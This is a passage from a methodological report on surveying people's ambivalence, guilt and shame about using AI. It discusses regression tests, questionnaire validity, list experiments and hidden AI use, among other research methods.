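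Measurement error explains some of the gap. If we assume the objective scores in the first experiment had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation without error would be about 0.44 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.68. Error explains less of the gap in the later experiments, where the subjective answers were consistent and Priester and Petty computed the objective scores from the number of good and bad traits they had shown participants. The best correlation in those experiments was still only 0.52.

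The rest of the gap probably arises because people can hold two evaluations without both coming to mind at once. Having to choose between two options narrows the gap, because it reminds people of what they would give up. What people have just read can also affect the gap. In *When Objective Ambivalence Predicts Subjective Ambivalence*, Ng, See and Wallace (2022) asked 136 students in Singapore about flu vaccination and then showed them a message in favour of it. Objective scores predicted felt ambivalence among students whose message gave facts, but not among those whose message used emotional language.

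The correlation across the whole group was only 0.09, which may be partly due to the questions. Students rated how "delightful" and "exciting" a yearly flu vaccination was, and someone who is glad to be protected could say it is neither.

The two measures can also produce different results for the same event. In Stapels and Eyssel (2021), *Robocalypse?*, 163 German students read about a home robot that either acted on its own initiative or waited for commands. Students felt more torn about the independent robot, but their objective scores were no higher. The difference in felt ambivalence was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the students' readiness to use technology, so this is weak evidence that independence makes robots more troubling.

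### When an ambivalence score predicts something

Most regular chatbot users probably see more good than bad in their own use. Their weaker rating is therefore the negative one, which makes Kaplan's score twice N. If a survey of chatbot users finds that people with higher ambivalence scores use AI less, this may only mean that people who see more harm in AI use it less, rather than that feeling torn holds them back.

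This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that weekly hours of AI use always equal 4 + P − N, so that ambivalence has no effect of its own.

| Group | Ratings (P, N) | Kaplan scores | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | (4, 0), (4, 1), (4, 2), (4, 3) | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| Critics | (0, 4), (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 4) | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Ambivalence would correlate perfectly with less AI use in a survey of only the fans, and with more use in a survey of only the critics, but neither correlation would be evidence that ambivalence affects use.

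Locke and Braun found this pattern in real data when they asked 286 American students about six activities and computed Griffin scores. More ambivalent students exercised less, gave blood less often and were less likely to eat a low-fat diet, but they drank and cheated more. One could theorise from this that mixed feelings discourage good behaviour and loosen restraint on bad behaviour.

The simpler explanation was that students who were mainly positive about exercise outnumbered those who were mainly negative by 51 to 1, so the ambivalence score for exercise mostly measured dislike of it. For cheating, the ratio was 1 to 29, and the score mostly measured how much students saw in its favour. Opinions about watching television were evenly divided, and the ambivalence score for television predicted nothing.

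In *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There*, Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008) also object that single ambivalence scores mix up the effect of ambivalence with the effects of the two ratings.

The remedy is to test whether ambivalence improves a prediction that already uses P and N. Locke and Braun do this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each variable contributes to an outcome. They add a variable B, which is +1 for people whose positive rating is higher, −1 for people whose negative rating is higher, and 0 for ties. The full model for an outcome Y is:

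Y = b0 + b1P + b2N + b3B + b4(B × P) + b5(B × N) + error

The researcher builds it in three steps:

1. Enter P and N.
2. Add B.
3. Add B × P and B × N, and check whether the prediction improves.

The last step tests ambivalence by letting the effect of each rating depend on whether it is the stronger or the weaker one. A regression on Kaplan's score alone implicitly includes these terms, since the score equals P + N − (B × P) + (B × N), but it assumes without testing that all four have effects of the same size.

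The third step explained less than 1% more of the variation in students' behaviour for any activity, and the improvement was never significant. It explained between 1.3% and 6.6% more of the variation in how conflicted students felt for every activity except exercise, although some of these gains were only marginally significant. The score therefore helped somewhat to predict felt conflict, but P and N were enough to predict behaviour.

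A shorter version of the test adds only |P − N| to a model that already contains P and N. Adding the Kaplan or Griffin score instead improves the model by exactly the same amount, because each score is a weighted sum of P, N and |P − N|. The longer version is more flexible because it allows the two ratings to behave differently.

Locke and Braun warn against subtracting the sample averages from P and N before calculating B, although many analysts do this to their variables before a regression. If the averages were 3 for P and 1 for N, ratings of 3 and 2 would become 0 and 1, and a mildly positive person would be counted as negative.

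The test also needs enough people whose P is higher than their N, and enough whose N is higher than their P. If every respondent's P is at least as high as their N, then |P − N| equals P − N, and the model already contains that information. A survey of keen chatbot users could therefore fail to find an effect of ambivalence even if there was one.

Locke and Braun defend entering P and N first by arguing that a quantity defined by P and N cannot come before them in any causal or statistical model. They are answering the objection that this order is unfair because ambivalence could be the real cause and the two ratings only its components. Their argument is convincing for objective scores, but less so for felt ambivalence, which researchers can measure independently and add to a model alongside P and N.

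In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel cite a study in which ambivalence towards AI explained more of people's intentions than one-sided attitudes alone. By Locke and Braun's standard, this result supports ambivalence as a predictor only if the comparison included P and N as separate variables.

### Measurement error and cut-offs

People don't answer consistently enough for a single pair of ratings to be very precise. The difference, P − N, shows which way a person leans, while the sum, P + N, helps to separate torn people from indifferent ones. When P and N are negatively correlated, as they often are, the sum is less reliable than the difference, so the imprecision mainly affects the measurement of ambivalence.

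Suppose the positive (P) and negative (N) ratings each have a reliability of 0.7, have equal variances and unrelated errors, and correlate at −0.3. This correlation is close to the −0.32 reported in *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping* (2026), in which people chose their own ambivalent topics. The reliability of P − N is then (0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, but that of P + N is only (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 0.57. Such a survey would distinguish supporters from opponents more reliably than it would distinguish people with strong mixed feelings from people with little feeling either way.

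Asking several questions about each side makes the score more reliable. *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship* (2019) had people rate how well "good", "favorable" and "positive" described their attitude, along with three negative words. Both sets had an alpha above 0.9. If each rating in the previous example had a reliability of 0.93, the reliability of P + N would rise to 0.9. But near-synonyms are bound to produce similar answers, so a high alpha doesn't show that the words cover everything people like or dislike about AI.

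Random errors in the ratings make balanced people look less ambivalent and one-sided people look more ambivalent, so they don't simply cancel out. A person whose true ratings are 2 and 2 has a Griffin score of 2. If one answer is a step too high, the score falls to 1.5, and if one is a step too low, it falls to 0.5. For someone whose true ratings are 4 and 0, the ends of the scale, any error raises the score because it can only bring the ratings closer together.

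Journalists reporting on surveys usually need a percentage, so someone has to decide who counts as ambivalent. None of the formulas has a natural cut-off. Of the four invented respondents in the first table, three count as ambivalent if the cut-off is a Griffin score above 0, two if it is above 1, and one if it is above 2, so the reported figure could be 75%, 50% or 25%. Splitting a sample at its median score is worse, because about half the respondents will be classed as ambivalent regardless of their views.

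A rule based on the answer labels is easier to defend. The mindfulness study's labels were "not at all", "slightly", "quite" and "extremely", so a researcher using them could report how many people chose at least "quite" on both sides. Readers can then judge whether to call those people ambivalent. A table showing how many people gave each combination of P and N is better, because others can apply their own rule to it. Latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, avoids a fixed cut-off but requires other choices. Most analyses don't require dividing people into groups, and doing so loses the difference between someone just above the cut-off and someone at the maximum.

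### When to prefer the subjective measure

The subjective measure is usually the better choice for studying discomfort, putting off decisions or trying to make up one's mind. Hahn and colleagues note that researchers have mostly linked such consequences to felt ambivalence. The subjective measure is also useful when nearly everyone in the sample leans the same way, since the regression test then has little variation to analyze.

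The subjective measure has its own weaknesses. Joan's mother might report a lot of indecision about chatbots because she knows almost nothing about them, and her score would make her look torn. People may also report conflict partly to make a good impression. Ng and colleagues cite research in which ambivalence on controversial issues conveyed a positive self-image, and saying you are torn about AI may likewise sound more thoughtful than being all for it.

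A subjective score also doesn't show what the conflict is about, or whether someone who feels calm today holds opposing views that could cause conflict later. Two people might both report no conflict over their use of AI, one with ratings of 4 and 0 and the other with ratings of 4 and 4. If their employer told staff to decide by Friday whether to keep using it, the second person would be much more likely to start feeling torn.

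## Measuring guilt and shame about using AI

A high ambivalence score does not show whether Joan thinks she has done anything wrong. If she says she feels bad about using her chatbot on a grant application, she may mean guilt towards Peter, fear of the funder's judgement, or doubt that she could still write one alone. Some questionnaires count all of these as guilt, so researchers have to check what each score measures.

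### Three questionnaires and what they measure

*Understanding AI guilt* (Chan, 2025) presents a scale of students' AI guilt, tested on 121 secondary school pupils at an exhibition on AI in teaching. Its three dimensions are perceived laziness or inauthenticity, fear of judgement, and concerns about identity and self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability to succeed). Chan had found the same dimensions in students' written answers a year earlier.

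The scale therefore mixes guilt with other feelings, as the written answers did. If a researcher adds the scores for the three dimensions, a pupil who sees nothing wrong with AI but has a strict teacher can get a fairly high guilt score.

Chan refined the scale with Cronbach's alpha and principal component analysis, a method that combines items whose answers rise and fall together. These methods can show that items belong together, but not that they measure guilt. The sample of 121 pupils was also small. A common guideline is to recruit ten people per draft item, or about 300 in all, so this sample would be enough for only 12 items.

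The nine-item SAG-AI scale (Shame and Guilt related to AI tools) from Cipriani and colleagues gives separate scores for guilt, shame and impostor feelings. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was developed. Experts first rated draft items, and the developers kept those the experts agreed were relevant. The developers then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, answer these items as 300 imaginary British people of specified ages, genders and ethnicities, and used the simulated answers to choose nine items and sort them into three groups. In February 2025, they tested the scale on 301 real adults in the United Kingdom.

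The real answers fitted the three groups well on most measures, but one measure of error was at the limit of what researchers usually accept. After allowing for measurement error, guilt correlated with shame at 0.63 and with impostor feelings at 0.79. Guilt and impostor feelings therefore share about 62% of their variation, so it is uncertain how much the guilt score differs from a sense of not deserving credit. The evidence that guilt differs from shame is better, partly because the two are linked in opposite directions to how often people use AI.

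The simulated answers reproduced the grouping of the items in the human answers, but differed clearly from them in levels of guilt and shame and in how much those levels varied. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that simulated answers can help with an early draft of a scale but cannot replace human ones.

In the published version of SAG-AI, each of the three scores has an alpha of at least 0.75. At 0.75, a quarter of the variation in scores is error, which is acceptable for comparing groups but poor for assessing one person. SAG-AI has no separate score for fear of judgement, so a person's fear of exposure could raise their shame or impostor score.

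Vassallo asked 109 academics about several reactions to AI, and 35% worried that AI undermines their credibility, while 26% felt that they were "cheating". Feeling like a cheat is closer to guilt than worrying about credibility, though people can call something cheating without feeling bad about it.

Vassallo found that guilt was stronger before use than after it by comparing the item about credibility with one about remorse. These items differ in content as well as timing. Academics may worry about their reputations more than they feel remorse, no matter when a researcher asks. Non-users also answered the item about remorse, and Vassallo interpreted their answers as anticipated remorse, so the result for guilt "after use" includes people who had not used AI.

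Vassallo then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found four groups:

- comfortable adopters, with low guilt and high use (27%)
- guilty non-users, with moderate guilt and low use (29%)
- cautious users, with moderate guilt and selective use (28%)
- morally distressed avoiders, with high guilt and minimal use (16%)

The last group contains only about 17 people. Cluster analysis will find groups in almost any data, so these four need confirmation in another sample. The 3.5% response rate implies that Vassallo approached about 3,100 academics, and those who replied may have been unusually troubled by AI or unusually keen on it. Vassallo suggests that the low response may reflect moral disengagement or institutional silence about ethics, but academics also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to ethics.

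| | Chan | Cipriani and colleagues | Vassallo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Part of "laziness or inauthenticity" | Separate score | Feeling of cheating, remorse |
| Fear of judgement | Counted as guilt | No separate score | Counted as anticipatory guilt |
| Low confidence | Counted as guilt | Part of impostor feelings | No reported score |

### Comparing AI with other kinds of help

Someone who feels guilty about accepting any help may score high on all three questionnaires, even if AI has little to do with their guilt. To find out whether AI makes a difference, researchers need to compare it with something else.

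Givi and colleagues made such comparisons in experiments where participants imagined sending heartfelt messages. Participants felt as guilty about secretly using a friend's help as about using AI, so the guilt does not depend on the writer being a machine. They felt no guilt about a printed card, which also takes little effort, so low effort is not enough to cause it. Givi and colleagues attribute the guilt to a source-credit discrepancy, a gap between who wrote the message and who appears to have written it. Hass (2026), whose dissertation *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* includes the same experiments, also concludes that people feel guilty because they see the act as dishonest.

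Effort may still matter when the recipient expects it. Hass told TechRadar, in *I write about AI for a living*, that guilt arises when "the recipient expects genuine personal investment", and participants felt guiltier about messages to close friends than to acquaintances. Testing messages openly labelled as AI-written would help to separate the effects of effort and deception. If people still felt guilty about sending them, deception could not be the only cause.

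Both accounts of the experiments give the direction of these effects but not their size, so the guilt could have been slight.

In two studies reported in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked adults who used AI at least twice a week to recall, in random order, one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants rated how they had felt while making each work, from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") through 4 ("moderately") to 7 ("extremely"). The 201 Americans in the first study answered one question about guilt and one about shame, and the 250 Britons in the second answered three about each.

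| Average rating | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, United States | 1.48 | 2.16 |
| Shame, United States | 1.55 | 1.99 |
| Guilt, United Kingdom | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Shame, United Kingdom | 1.40 | 1.66 |

People felt guiltier about work they had made with AI, but most did not feel very guilty. The British average for work made with AI was 1.84, which is 0.84 above the bottom of the scale. Work made without AI scored 0.41 above the bottom, so about half of the guilt was there without AI. If the questionnaire had asked only about work made with AI, all of the guilt would have seemed to come from using AI.

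An average can also hide a few people who feel very guilty. The British average of 1.84 could arise if 14% of people answered 7 and everyone else answered 1, or if 84% answered 2 and the rest answered 1. The actual spread lies between these extremes. A report on guilt should therefore show how many people chose each answer.

The American participants rated ten negative emotions, and only guilt and shame were clearly higher for work made with AI. The average of all ten was not significantly higher (1.85 against 1.76), so the effect would not have shown up in a general measure of bad feelings.

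The British participants also rated how authentic they had felt, on an agreement scale from 1 to 7. Their average fell from 6.21 without AI to 4.97 with it, a much larger change than in guilt. Feeling inauthentic is different from feeling that one has done wrong, so a scale that counts inauthenticity as guilt, as Chan's does, may make AI guilt look much stronger than it is.

These studies cannot prove that AI caused the guilt. People chose which works to describe, and they may have used AI for the ones they cared about less or had to rush. The studies also left out anyone who feels too guilty to use AI regularly.

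### What people may feel guilty about

Joan might feel guilty about her chatbot for at least six reasons:

| Source of guilt | What Joan might think |
|---|---|
| Deception | "Peter believes I wrote this." |
| Lack of effort | "The family deserved more of my time." |
| Lost skill | "I'm letting my writing go." |
| Unfair advantage | "Other charities are doing this the hard way." |
| Harm to artists or workers | "It learned from writers who were never paid." |
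| Energy use | "I'm using a data centre to write a thank-you note." |

The three questionnaires mostly deal with the user's own honesty, effort and ability. Chan's dimension of laziness or inauthenticity covers deception and lack of effort, and Chan also drew on the pupils' worries about losing skills when developing the scale. Vassallo's results include cheating, and some of the academics wrote that they feared losing their skills. Cipriani and colleagues sort their items by emotion, so a high guilt score on SAG-AI doesn't show what the person feels guilty about.

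None of the three questionnaires includes harm to artists or other workers, or energy use, among its dimensions or reported results. One of Chan's students, who was considering a career in art, feared that AI "would replace me". This is worry about the student's own future rather than guilt, which would mean feeling responsible for what happens to other artists. Joan could feel very guilty about the junior jobs she expects AI to eliminate and still get a low score on these questionnaires.

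Losing a skill is also a debatable source of guilt. Joan may call the feeling regret if she thinks she has harmed only herself, but she may feel guilty towards her employer if she thinks the charity pays her to maintain her writing skills.

*Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students at four American universities, in which unfair advantage came up. One student felt guilty and awkward when a classmate talked about doing badly, because she had used AI. Many of the students were frustrated with themselves even when the course rules allowed their use of AI. One said that it "always feels bad", even when he asked only for an example problem.

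Researchers need to know the source of the guilt because different sources have different remedies. Joan could end the deception by telling Peter, but telling him would not compensate writers or reduce electricity use.

People also differ over which tasks they are comfortable using AI for. Chan's students were fairly comfortable using it for research and ideas, but less so for writing. By contrast, an Australian student in Wonkhe's *Shame and fear won’t fix students’ AI use* accepted help with grammar and cutting paragraphs, then added, "But research? Do it yourself." *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises research by Qu and Wang, which found that the influence of guilt on undergraduates' AI use varied with their field and with whether the task was creative or routine. A question about guilt over "using AI" should name a task, because otherwise each person may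 imagine a different one.

### Asking people who do not use AI

Joan's mother has never used a chatbot, so she can only predict how guilty she would feel using one, and her prediction may be wrong. Some of the academics in Vassallo's survey wrote that their guilt was strongest at first and faded with use. This may be because people adapt, but it could also be that those who kept feeling guilty stopped using AI and so couldn't report that their guilt faded.

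Averaging non-users' predicted guilt with users' reported guilt can produce a false trend. Suppose 50 users report average guilt of 1 on a scale from 0 to 6, while 50 non-users predict an average of 3, so the overall average is 2. A year later, 25 of the non-users have started using AI and report an average of 1, while everyone else's answers are the same. The overall average is now 1.5. A newspaper could report that guilt about AI has fallen by a quarter, although the original users feel as guilty as before.

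Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of guilt separately. To compare users with non-users, they can ask everyone to imagine the same task, such as signing a thank-you letter written by AI. They can also ask users about the last time they did something similar. The gap between users' imagined and remembered guilt gives a rough idea of how well people predict their guilt, though non-users may predict less accurately because they have no experience using AI.

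People may avoid AI for reasons other than guilt. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey that asked 48 researchers who had not used generative AI in their research to choose their reasons from a list.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 70.8% |
| Plagiarism or academic misconduct | 70.8% |
| Preference for human thinking and writing | 66.7% |
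| Originality and creativity | 64.6% |
| Unclear guidelines or none | 41.7% |
| Unfamiliarity, or never having considered it | 39.6% |
| Limited time or interest | 35.4% |
| Privacy or confidentiality | 35.4% |
| Difficulty of access | 6.3% |
| Risk to reputation | 4.2% |

A list like this lets people give practical reasons as easily as moral ones. It also separates reputation, which only two people chose, from misconduct, which 34 chose. The low number for reputation contrasts with the 35% of Vassallo's academics who worried about their credibility, although the surveys asked different questions of different people. "Concerns about plagiarism or academic misconduct" is still ambiguous, because someone might choose it either because they believe using AI is wrong or because they fear being accused.

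### Questions that presume guilt

Asking "How guilty do you feel about using AI?" suggests that guilt is the normal response. Chan's earlier request that students describe a time when they had felt guilty has the same fault. Chan then asked whether ethical guidelines "could help mitigate AI guilt". A student who had never felt guilty had no natural way to answer either question.

Carson and colleagues reduced this problem in their second study by randomly mixing the items on guilt, shame and disgust with positive ones, such as feeling inspired or proud, so that guilt didn't stand out. An open question before the list is better still, because it shows who mentions guilt unprompted. However, it will miss people who feel guilty but don't think of the word.

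Hamilton and colleagues avoided naming emotions in their interviews, which made it less likely that the interviewers would suggest guilt to the students. They asked students how comfortable they were telling classmates and professors about their AI use, what had happened when someone saw them using it, and what responsibilities they had as students. The interviewers were also undergraduates, so that students would not have to admit AI use to a lecturer. But the researchers were looking for guilt and shame when they analysed the transcripts, and another team might have read some of the same answers as embarrassment.

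Social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good, can lower or raise the guilt people report. Respondents might deny feeling guilty about using AI because admitting it would imply that they had done wrong. They might also exaggerate their guilt to show that they have a conscience. Anonymity may encourage people to admit wrongdoing, but researchers can't assume that an anonymous survey measures guilt accurately.

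Fear of judgement needs its own question partly because the fear may be realistic. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants, in which using AI for personal messages or other tasks often harmed people's reputations. Someone may correctly expect others to judge them for using AI and still see nothing wrong with using it.

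### How little is known about the general public

None of the three questionnaires is yet validated for the general public. SAG-AI comes closest, because its developers tested it on a sample of adults that matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. But the sample came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Its members may be more at ease with technology than the average Briton, so a probability sample could give different results.

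The national poll questions compared earlier in this report covered excitement, concern, benefit and harm, but not guilt. According to a 2024 article cited by Chan, 36% of Generation Z felt guilty about using AI tools for work tasks. That figure covers one generation and one setting. It can't be compared directly with the 26% of Vassallo's academics who felt they were cheating, or with the low averages Carson and colleagues found, because each comes from a different question.

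### A draft set of items

The following items are a starting point for a survey of the general public. AI users answer all five questions.

1. What was the last thing you used an AI tool, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, to help you with? (Open answer)
2. How did you feel about using it for that? (Open answer)
3. How strongly, if at all, did you feel each of the following? (The five statements below, in random order, from 0, "not at all", to 6, "extremely")
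4. Was anything about using AI for this wrong, in your view? If so, what? (Open answer, followed by a list of the six sources of guilt, "something else" and "nothing")
5. Think of the last time another person helped you with something similar. How strongly, if at all, did you feel each of the following? (The same five statements)

| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Guilt | I had done something wrong by accepting this help. |
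| Shame | I had fallen short of the person I want to be. |
| Fear of judgement | People would think less of me if they knew. |
| Low confidence | I could not have done it well by myself. |
| Satisfaction | I had made good use of my time. |

Everyone, including non-users, then imagines having AI write a thank-you letter that they sign and send. They rate the same statements, with "would feel" instead of "did feel". Joan might rate guilt high and shame low, and choose deception as the source. Peter, if he secretly used AI himself, might rate only fear of judgement high.

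The first check is to ask a few dozen people to explain their answers aloud. If they say they chose the guilt statement because they were afraid of being caught, that statement needs rewriting. Each feeling also needs two or three more statements, because researchers cannot calculate alpha from a single one. They can then use a new, larger sample to test whether guilt and fear of judgement form separate factors, and whether users and non-users, or younger and older people, understand the statements in the same way.

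Researchers could test whether the guilt items measure guilt or fear of judgement by telling a random half of participants that nobody will find out who wrote the imagined letter. This should reduce fear of judgement but leave guilt much as it was. If scores for both fall equally, the guilt items are probably measuring fear of judgement. In another version, the letter could state that AI wrote it, which should reduce guilt about deception but not guilt about energy use.

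*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use and tests it more thoroughly than most. Its six studies, with 1,341 participants, included tests of whether people's scores stayed stable over time and whether high scorers were better at judging the truth of what a chatbot told them. For testing whether guilt scores are stable, a question about the imagined letter is more suitable than one about the last real use, since people may have used AI for something quite different by the time they answer again.

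To test whether guilt scores relate to behaviour, researchers could have people write something with AI and then give them the chance to credit it. People who feel guilty about deception should be more likely to credit it. *Self-report scale for differentiating state experiences of guilt and shame* (Piazza and Giner-Sorolla, 2011) advises against asking people what they feel like doing, such as making amends, before observing what they do, because the question may influence their behaviour.

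## Estimating AI use that people hide

Questions about guilt over using AI work only if people first admit that they use it. Joan has kept her chatbot secret from Peter, and she might keep it secret from a researcher too. If many people do the same, a survey will underestimate how common AI use is, and its guilt scores may leave out some of the people who feel guiltiest.

### Why people hide it

Many people expect others to think less of them for using AI, and they are often right. Jessica Reif told PsyPost that employees at several organisations hesitated to use AI because of the social consequences, not because the output was poor. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether this worry was justified. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, people who used AI at work correctly expected others to doubt their competence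 and motivation.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by the same researchers, describes three of their studies. Employees expected to seem lazier and less competent for getting help from AI than for getting it from another source. People who rated employees who used AI did find them lazier and less competent, even compared with employees who had other kinds of help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI hired AI users less often. If the penalty comes mainly from non-users, it should shrink as more managers start using AI.

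The penalty also depends on the task. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code and varied only whether the engineer had supposedly used AI. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The University of Kent studies found far less criticism of AI for writing code than for personal messages. These findings are compatible because people who read a personal message also judge how much the sender cares.

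Other people hide their AI use for practical reasons. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers depend on public reviews and may fear that clients will trust them less. Some people in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that a simple "made with AI" label would make them lose credit for their own part of the work. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an employee avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues because "it's just best not to agitate them". She described AI as the faster and more efficient method, which doesn't sound like guilt.

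Students also have reason to fear punishment. At the Vietnamese university studied in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), students who cheat fail the subject the first time and face expulsion if they do it again. Even students who follow the rules may have a reason to hide their AI use. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) cites a survey in which 54% of British students said fear of a cheating accusation put them off using AI. Hiding AI use therefore doesn't by itself show that a person feels guilty.

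People who hide AI use from colleagues or teachers may still admit it in a survey. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) measures concealment with statements such as "I intend to keep my use of AI tools private." A student who agrees has largely admitted to the researchers that they use AI. Estimating how much AI use people hide from surveys requires separate evidence.

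### Asking students about their peers

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by as much as 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) investigated whether social desirability bias could explain this. They asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates the same questions about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure for their peers was about 90%.

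This method is a form of indirect questioning. Students who would be embarrassed to admit their own AI use can tell the truth about their peers' use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas adds that students typically thought their peers used AI four to five days a week, while their most common answer for themselves was zero to one day.

The University of Chicago explains that students' reports of their own AI use should match their estimates of their peers' use, because every student is also one of the peers. But this holds only if students know what their peers do. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers themselves raise a rival explanation, that students overestimate their peers' use because they hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink, too.

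Ling and colleagues then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Students said that admitting to AI use makes a person look lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned the risk of expulsion. These answers are good evidence that AI use is embarrassing on campus, but weaker evidence about what causes the gap, because the students were guessing why other people had answered as they did, and one of them gave the rival explanation.

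Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because ChatGPT is open on so many laptops in class. The same kind of evidence may lead students to overestimate how much their peers use AI.

The wording of the question may also have widened the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If students took this as a yes-or-no question about a typical student, the 90% is the share who think the typical student uses AI, not an estimate of how many students use it. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, and every student who knew this would answer yes. The gap in days per week is harder to explain this way.

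In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at a selective American college and found that over 80% reported using AI for academic work, a higher share than among the Chicago students. Either the Chicago students under-reported their use or AI use differs between the two colleges.

Records of the students' actual AI use would help distinguish between the two explanations. If about 60% had used AI, that would mean students had overestimated their peers' use. If about 90% had, it would mean they had under-reported their own. A figure in between would mean that both had happened.

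Two cheaper tests don't require records:

- **A visible but harmless habit.** Researchers could also ask about something like listening to music while studying. If students overestimate their peers' use of headphones as well, visibility alone can produce a gap.
- **Stronger privacy.** Researchers could give a random half of the students a more convincing guarantee of anonymity. If students are hiding their use from the researchers, more of them should admit it, while their estimates for peers should stay the same.

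The direction of the gap is not conclusive either. Imas expects it to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, because employees there may exaggerate their own use. But it could also reverse if employees successfully hide their AI use from one another, as the students in Hamilton and colleagues' interviews tried to do, because they would then underestimate how many of their colleagues use it.

### How a list experiment works

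A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive behaviour is without revealing who does it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many employees have passed off AI writing as their own. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The researcher randomly divides 1,000 employees into two groups of 500.
2. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I drank coffee yesterday". Each person reports how many are true, but not which ones.
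3. The treatment group sees the same four statements plus "In the past month, I have passed off something written by AI as my own work".
4. The researcher subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

If Joan is in the treatment group and answers 3, nobody can tell whether the AI statement is one of the three. Suppose the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.45. Random assignment should give both groups a similar average for the harmless statements, so the extra 0.35 comes from the AI statement. The estimate is that 35% of employees have passed off AI writing as their own.

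This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124, or about 12 percentage points

The true figure could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. If the researcher asked all 1,000 people directly and 35% said yes, the margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 0.030, or about 3 percentage points

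The list experiment would need about 17,000 people to be as precise, because most of the variation in its answers comes from the items about bicycles and coffee, which the researcher isn't trying to measure.

However, a direct question can give a precise but wrong answer. With 1,000 people, the standard error is 6.3 points for the list experiment and 1.5 points for the direct question. But if more than about 6% of the whole sample falsely deny the behaviour, the direct question has the larger typical error.

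The wide margin is a bigger problem for researchers who want to know whether people who feel guilty hide more of their AI use. The method never shows who has done what, so researchers can't link hidden use to one person's guilt score, but they can compare the estimates for people with high and low guilt scores. If each half of the sample contains 500 people, each estimate has a margin of about 18 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 25 points.

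Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully. If all of them are true of someone who has also done the sensitive thing, that person's honest answer reveals it. In Nguyen and Goto's experiment, ten of the 467 people in one treatment group gave the highest possible answer, which amounted to admitting the sensitive behavior. Others in the same position may have lowered their answer to avoid this. Researchers can reduce the risk by including one harmless statement that is true of nearly everyone and one that is true of hardly anyone.

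### Two list experiments on cheating with AI

Nguyen and Goto used list experiments to estimate how many students had cheated with AI, as did Newton. They also asked their control groups directly whether they had cheated with AI. The margins of error in the table are for 95% confidence.

| | Nguyen and Goto | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Four schools of a Vietnamese university, May 2023 | British undergraduates beyond first year, recruited through Prolific, August 2024 |
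| Control and treatment groups | 457 and 467 | 616 and 640 |
| Harmless statements | 4 | 6 |
| Sensitive statement | Had cheated in assignments or tests using ChatGPT | Had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months |
| List estimate | 23.7% (± 13) | 21.9% (± 13) |
| Direct question | 9.6% (± 3) | 8.9% (± 2) |

In both studies, the list estimate was more than twice the direct one. The gaps were 14 and 13 points, each with a margin of error almost as large, so neither study is convincing alone. Pooling them gives a gap of 13 or 14 points with a margin of about 9. This is reasonable evidence that direct questions miss some cheating, but it doesn't establish how much.

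Part of Newton's gap may come from a difference in answer options rather than from hiding. The direct question included the answer "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", and 9.4% chose it. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to decide whether to count the statement. If they all counted it, the comparable direct figure would be about 18%, close to the list estimate of 22%.

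Students disagreed about what counts as cheating. One used AI to turn notes into a first draft and called this cheating "by technicality". Another had AI write an essay plan and said it was not cheating.

Nguyen and Goto gave a third group of 462 students a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The list estimate was 21.6%, and 22.5% of the control group admitted the intention when asked directly. These figures are close, but the 14-point margin of error is too wide to rule out some hiding. Fear of punishment could explain why students would hide past cheating but admit to planning more, since a university can punish a student for cheating but hardly for intending to. If shame were the main reason for hiding, students should have been reluctant to admit the intention too.

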